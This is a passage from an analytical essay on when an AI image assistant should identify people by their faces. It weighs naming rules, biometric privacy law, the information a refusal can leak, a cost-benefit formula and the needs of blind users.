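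One rule would let the model name someone only when the image shows them in a public role. Residents could then get the councillor's name when they have a reason to want it. The rule is adapted from how American courts treat officials, but the published rules of Anthropic, Amazon and Google don't work this way. The model has to interpret the scene correctly, and a close-up of the councillor's face shows no scene. Users could also fake a scene, for example by pasting the baker onto a council platform.

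The last option is a graded answer, which gives the role or the event and leaves out the name. Often this is all the user wanted. Wikipedia's editors do something similar when they write about an event instead of the person caught up in it. For the 2016 picture it works better than the other rules, but a description can identify someone as surely as a name can. The fan would know who "the star's sister" is, and the man on the train could use "a baker who films her loaves" to find her shop.

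| Rule | Councillor on the platform | Baker on a train | Man in the 2016 picture | Sister beside the star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never name by face | No name | No name | No name | No name |
| Name anyone recognised | Her name, if the model has learned it | Her name, if the model has learned it | His name, if captions gave it | Her name, or another woman's |
| A million followers | No name | No name until she has a million | No name | No name |
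| Google's closed list | No name | No name | No name | No name |
| Public role shown in the image | Her name | No name | No name | No name |
| Role or event only | "A member of the council" | "A baker who films her loaves" | "A guest asleep at a wedding" | "The star's sister" |

Only the rule about public roles gets the names right in all four photos, but it doesn't cover explaining the joke. A developer could therefore combine it with a graded answer for famous pictures, limited to the pictures themselves. Film stars could stay on a closed list with an opt-out, since nobody seriously disputes that they are public figures. For everyone in between, the threshold would depend on what the photo shows.

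### The face comes before the decision

Every rule based on fame requires the assistant to recognise a face before it can decide whether to say the name. For example, it can't tell that a woman photographed on a train is too obscure to name until it has identified her as a baker with 8,000 followers. By then it has already done what the threshold was meant to prevent, except for telling the user who she is.

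A closed list has the same problem in a milder form. The software has to compare every stranger's face with the list to check that she isn't on it. The comparison reveals nothing else about her, but it still involves analysing her face.

A rule against naming people doesn't reliably stop a vision-language model from recognising them. Caldarella and colleagues found that models sometimes gave a celebrity's name when asked only to describe a picture. Redmond, a blind Irish user of Be My Eyes' GPT-4 tool, wrote in 2023 that it had once told him someone's name without his asking. He wrote that the tool recognised faces even though it was not designed to.

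One way to avoid this is to hide faces before the model sees the picture. In 2023 some people who uploaded photos to Microsoft's Bing chatbot got a message that a "privacy blur" had hidden the faces. But a light blur may not be enough, as the earlier tests with blocked-out faces suggest, and a heavy one prevents the assistant from describing facial expressions, which many blind users want it to do.

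The rule about public roles lets the assistant limit face comparison by checking the scene first. It can judge whether a version of the photo with the people covered up shows a council meeting. If so, it uncovers only the people on the platform and compares their faces with the portraits of that council's nine members. Otherwise it compares no faces. If 100 out of 10,000 uploaded photos come from council meetings, and the scene check identifies exactly those, the assistant would try to recognise people in only 100 photos, compared with all 10,000 under a fame rule. A few residents who had wandered onto the platform would still have their faces compared with the portraits.

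### What biometric law says about that step

Biometric laws apply to the analysis of a face, so a company can break them without telling a user the person's name. Discussing OpenAI's early worries about its image model, Deccan Herald explains that Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using biometric information such as a faceprint, a numerical description of a face that software can use to match it.

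Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to inform a person in writing and obtain a written release before collecting a scan of their face geometry. The law doesn't treat an ordinary photograph as a biometric identifier, and it has no exception for famous people. Individuals can sue, as the ACLU of Massachusetts points out in *Mark Zuckerberg has a dystopian vision for a surveillance society*, and the law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. According to Privacy SOS, the law prevents the pharmacy chain Walgreens and its supplier Cooler Screens from using recognition technology to identify individual customers in Illinois, although they could do so in other states.

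If the law applies to an assistant's analysis of faces, a fame rule is almost impossible to follow in Illinois. The company would need the baker's written consent before identifying her, but it can't ask for it until it knows who she is.

It is less clear whether the law applies. A vision-language model turns the whole picture into features that happen to contain information about the face, rather than measuring the distance between someone's eyes and storing the result under her name. Facebook had computed numerical "face signatures" for people in uploaded photos, including people who had no account. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court held that signatures that couldn't identify anyone were outside the Illinois law. A company could argue that this ruling covers every stranger its model can't name. A stranger's lawyer could reply that, as Shahgir and colleagues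 found, a model's internal features can often match faces it has no name for. The company's argument is much weaker for the baker, whom the model can name but doesn't.

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person, with a limited set of exceptions that doesn't include fame. One exception is explicit consent, which strangers in photos haven't given. Another covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but Europe's privacy regulators don't extend it to faceprints taken from posted photos.

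A rule against naming is easier to defend because of the word "purpose". A company that only wants its model to describe a street can say that it isn't trying to identify anyone, even if the model's features would make that possible. It can't say this if it checks whether each face belongs to a public figure, because working out who someone is becomes a step in its process. Regulators could still decide that a model that sometimes names people unasked is processing biometric data, whatever the company intended.

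The EU's AI Act separately bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras. It also classes many systems for "remote biometric identification" as high-risk, which subjects them to requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database.

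A closed list of celebrities is plainly a reference database. A model's weights are harder to classify because they contain no row for each person that anyone could look up or delete. The definition therefore fits a closed list better than a model trained on faces from billions of web pages, even though the list is safer for strangers. A regulator might well avoid this result by looking at what a system does instead of how it stores information. Until a court or regulator decides, a company that names officials in Europe takes a legal risk even if it names only people whom everyone agrees are public.

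### What a refusal gives away

Suppose a patient has heard that one of the 30 dentists in his town is a film star's sister. He uploads all 30 portraits from their practices' websites and asks who each person is. The assistant replies that it doesn't recognise the person in 29 of the portraits, but that it can't share that information for the other one. He can now tell which dentist is the sister, even though the assistant has named nobody.

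The difference in wording can help him even if it is less consistent. Suppose the assistant gives the guarded reply to 80% of photos of people it recognises but may not name, and by accident to 1% of photos of everyone else. Before he asks, the chance that a given dentist is the sister is 1 in 30, so the odds are 1 to 29. The guarded reply is 80 times as likely for the sister as for another dentist, so getting it raises the odds to 80 to 29, a chance of about 73%.

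If the assistant uses the same words for people it recognises and people it doesn't, the reply is equally likely in both cases, so the chance stays at 1 in 30. The words should also be true in both cases. "I don't know who this is" is false when the model has recognised the sister. "I don't name people from their faces" is a fair description of a model that never does. A model that names councillors at meetings could say it names people only in certain public settings.

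Anthropic's 2024 prompt went further by instructing Claude to act face blind. Reading it made Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, wonder whether versions of Claude without that instruction might be better at recognizing faces than he had thought. The instruction therefore revealed something about the model, but this doesn't harm the sister, because it doesn't show which faces the model knows.

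Models don't automatically refuse in uniform wording. OpenAI wanted GPT-4V's refusals to be concise, and measured how often they were. On questions that asked the model to guess at things a photo doesn't show, such as someone's personality, training raised the share of concise refusals from 7.5% to 50%. The model is old, and the test measured brevity rather than uniformity. But a developer that relies on uniform wording should test for it too, by having the model refuse to name both people it knows and people it doesn't, then checking whether a reader can tell the two sets of replies apart.

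Other parts of the answer can also reveal that the assistant recognised the sister. An assistant that searches the web only after recognising someone will take longer to reply about her. It might describe her as "elegant and used to cameras" because of what it has learned about her, or answer "no" to 20 suggested names and then decline to comment on the 21st. The developer has to make all of this uniform as well, so a resident whose photo of the councillor was too dark won't learn that a clearer one would have worked. The assistant can reduce this problem by offering everyone the same help, such as reading any caption or nameplate in the picture.

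### Weighing a right name against a wrong one

A simple calculation can help a developer decide when the assistant should name someone. Let *p* be the chance that the name is right. Let *B* be the benefit to the user of a right name, *H* the harm of exposure to the person in the photo, and *M* the harm of misnaming. Withholding the name counts as zero, so its cost is the benefit that the user misses. The assistant should give the name only if

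*pB* > *pH* + (1 − *p*)*M*

Both *B* and *H* are multiplied by *p*, because a right name produces the benefit and the exposure together. A wrong name produces neither, only *M*. If *B* is greater than *H*, rearranging gives

*p* > *M* / (*B* − *H* + *M*)

With the invented values *B* = 3, *H* = 1 and *M* = 4, *p* has to be above 4 / 6, or about 0.67. If *H* is at least as great as *B*, no accuracy is enough, because even a model that was always right would do at least as much harm as good.

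The same model can therefore need very different levels of accuracy for different photos, as these invented values show:

| Photo | *B* | *H* | *M* | *p* must be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The councillor speaking from the platform | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| The same photo, from a user who says the speaker took a bribe | 3 | 1 | 40 | 0.95 |
| The councillor at a playground | 1 | 3 | 4 | No accuracy is enough |
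| A copied clip of the baker at work, without credit | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| The man in the 2016 picture | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | No accuracy is enough |

For the baker's clip, the formula would let an assistant give a name that is probably wrong, because wrongly crediting another baker does little damage. The assistant should at least tell the user that it isn't sure.

The *p* in the formula is the share of names that are right in photos of that kind. It isn't the software's confidence score, unless the developer has checked that names given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In the earlier invented example, that share was 23% for councillors among everyone's photos and 98% for those on the platform, so only the second would pass. An official setting helps with every part of the calculation, because the user has more reason to want the name, naming the person reveals less about them,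 and the name is more likely to be correct.

Facebook's captions for blind users followed a similar logic, although they labelled objects and traits instead of naming people. According to Hanley and colleagues, the software generally had to be about 80% confident before it used a label, and as much as 98% confident for a few sensitive ones. If a correct label does no harm, so that *H* is zero, the 80% threshold makes sense when a wrong label does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and the 98% threshold makes sense when it does 49 times as much. The company also removed 103 of its 200 candidate labels. It dropped some because software had trouble learning them, but it left out gender, however confident the software might be, because it considered gender part of a person's identity. The formula treats the man in the 2016 picture the same way. Facebook didn't say it chose the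 percentages by a calculation like this, but they show that a large company can set different thresholds according to how much an error would hurt.

### What the formula hides

The user benefits, the person in the photo is exposed, and a wrong name mainly harms someone who isn't in the photo and may never learn why strangers are angry with her. The formula adds these effects together as though they all happened to one person. None of the people who could be harmed has any say in whether the user asks.

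Adding them up is especially unfair to the man at the wedding. Suppose naming him would do him harm worth 50 in total, and 10,000 people ask about the picture while the joke is popular. His harm per request is then 0.005. If each user gets mild satisfaction worth 0.01 from learning his name, *B* is greater than *H*, and the formula allows an accurate model to name him. Naming him becomes easier to justify as more people laugh at the picture and ask who he is. A developer can prevent this by also limiting the harm any one person may suffer, however many users would enjoy the answer.

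The average harm can also be high when nearly every request is close to harmless. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 people who ask about the baker on a train are merely curious, and that naming her to one of them does her a harm of 0.5. The other is a stalker, and naming her to him does a harm of 3,000. The average is about 3.5, which is more than the benefit of 3 in the councillor example. An assistant usually can't tell which user is the stalker, so *H* has to include him.

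The order problem adds a cost that the formula leaves out. If the assistant analyses *n* faces for each name that it gives, and each analysis costs *c* in lost privacy or legal risk, naming is worthwhile only if

*pB* − *pH* − (1 − *p*)*M* > *nc*

For the councillor on the platform, with *p* at 0.98, the left side is 1.88. If the assistant has to analyse 100 faces for every name, each analysis must add less than 0.0188 to the right side. If it checks the scene first and analyses only two faces, the limit rises to 0.94 per analysis.

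Only the ratios between *B*, *H* and *M* matter, since doubling all three leaves the required accuracy unchanged. This makes them easier to estimate, because researchers don't need to assign privacy an absolute value. They could show people photos and ask whether they would rather have strangers find their name ten times from photos like these or have someone wrongly accuse them once. Each participant should answer both as the user and as the person pictured, since people who answer only as users will probably rate exposure too low. The survey should include councillors, small creators and celebrities' relatives.

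A developer could estimate *B* by looking at what users do when the assistant gives no name. If most of them find the name on the council's website in 20 seconds, the assistant would have saved them only 20 seconds. Exposure is harder to measure because the people it harms may not know the cause. Complaints and opt-out requests would undercount it, for the same reason that delisting requests to Google come disproportionately from people with lawyers. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that *H* is low.

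### Blind users and the people around them

The benefit of a name also depends on who is asking. It is greater for a blind resident, who can't check the speaker against the council's portraits.

Hanley and colleagues report that participants in Facebook's research asked for face recognition, and that the company eventually added it to its automatic photo captions for blind users, naming people who had opted in. In November 2021, Facebook deleted the templates it used to recognise faces. In an update to *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021), the company said that captions would still mention that a photo contained a person, but would no longer say who it was.

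Two years later a similar dispute broke out over Be My Eyes. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried its GPT-4 tool from March to early August 2023, and by September a much larger group was requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. One tester was especially moved by descriptions of family members, including some who had died. But that summer the tool stopped describing faces to Jonathan Mosen, a blind New Zealander who runs an employment agency. He told the New York Times he felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. In September, Redmond found that it was rejecting every image that contained a face. Users were furious, and the descriptions returned the day after Be My Eyes published a statement about the problem.

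Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) separated describing a face from identifying it. The company was asking only for descriptions, and said that identification raised "very complicated legal issues" that would take longer to resolve. Most of the anger in 2023 was about losing descriptions, so it is weaker evidence of a demand for names than it may seem. Earlier research that Hanley and colleagues cite is more direct evidence. It found that blind people moving through public places would like to identify people they know, while a small percentage wanted information that would help them meet strangers in an emergency or find attractive ones. Meta's technology chief has said much the same about what blind people ask his company for, though he has a commercial interest because Meta sells glasses.

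Mosen's argument is strong, but it doesn't support naming everyone, because sighted people have to remember a name to put it to a face. A sighted passenger who has never seen the baker's videos doesn't learn her name by looking at her on the train. Equal access therefore means telling blind users which of their acquaintances, and perhaps which well-known people, are in the room, but it doesn't entitle them or anyone else to the names of strangers.

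A blind user may benefit more from a correct name, but a wrong one can also do more harm because she can't check it against the face. The testers at Be My Eyes complained that the tool sometimes made basic mistakes with misleading confidence. If being blind doubles both *B* and *M* in the councillor example, the required accuracy falls only slightly, from 0.67 to 8 / (6 − 1 + 8), or about 0.62. The higher benefit is a good reason to build the feature, but it hardly justifies accepting a less accurate version.

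Privacy advocates accept that blind people have a real need, but object to how much companies propose to build in response. Meta planned internally to offer a feature that names people through its glasses, first to attendees of a conference for the blind and later to the general public, according to MacRumors, though the conference release never happened. In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, Aboulafia (2026), who leads disability rights work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls this use of accessibility a Trojan horse. She points out that some blind people already use face recognition apps. But a feature that could name anyone with a public Instagram account would go far beyond that.

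The glasses may also film blind people, who can't see the small, dim recording light. Aboulafia adds that disabled people are more likely than others to suffer stalking and violence from partners, so they have more to lose if a stranger or a former partner can identify them. Mother Jones' *Is Meta using disabled people to promote its glasses?* (2026) notes that insurance companies have hired private investigators to watch people who claim disability benefits. Glasses that named people would make that work much easier.

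Disabled people disagree about this. Noah Currier, who is quadriplegic and runs a veterans' organisation that has helped Meta develop its glasses for about three years, told Mother Jones that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Rebecca Monteleone, who studies disability at the University of Toledo, fears that Meta could use its work with disabled people to justify the technology for everyone and make it harder to regulate. BGR's *Meta's New Smart Glasses Feature Could Be A Privacy Nightmare* reports that the ACLU raised a related worry in an April letter to Mark Zuckerberg, warning that because the glasses look ordinary, wearers, including police officers, could secretly identify the people around them. Promises to limit such a feature may not reassure the people it would name. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code Meta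 removed in June had been on 50 million phones, and that Meta had said the software didn't exist.

In 2023, OpenAI left open whether visually impaired users should receive special consideration. Redmond compared the question to the case of a blind passenger whose right to work with a guide dog outweighs a taxi driver's objection to having an animal in the car. He wrote that society hasn't yet decided whether a blind person's right to accurate descriptions of faces outweighs other people's wish not to have software analyse them.

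An exemption for blind users would tempt sighted people to claim they were blind, because many of them would like an assistant that names strangers. Guide dogs raise less of this problem, since they are of little use to someone who can see. If the company asked for proof, blind people would have to hand over medical information to get a feature meant to give them equal access.

Two narrower features would meet much of the need without an exemption. One would let a user's friends and colleagues agree to have their faces stored on the user's own device, so that the assistant could say when they were nearby. This needs no public-figure threshold because it identifies only people who have agreed. The other would compare faces at a council's public meetings with the council's own portraits. A blind resident could then ask which councillor had just spoken, and she wouldn't have to prove she was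 blind, because sighted residents could use the feature too.
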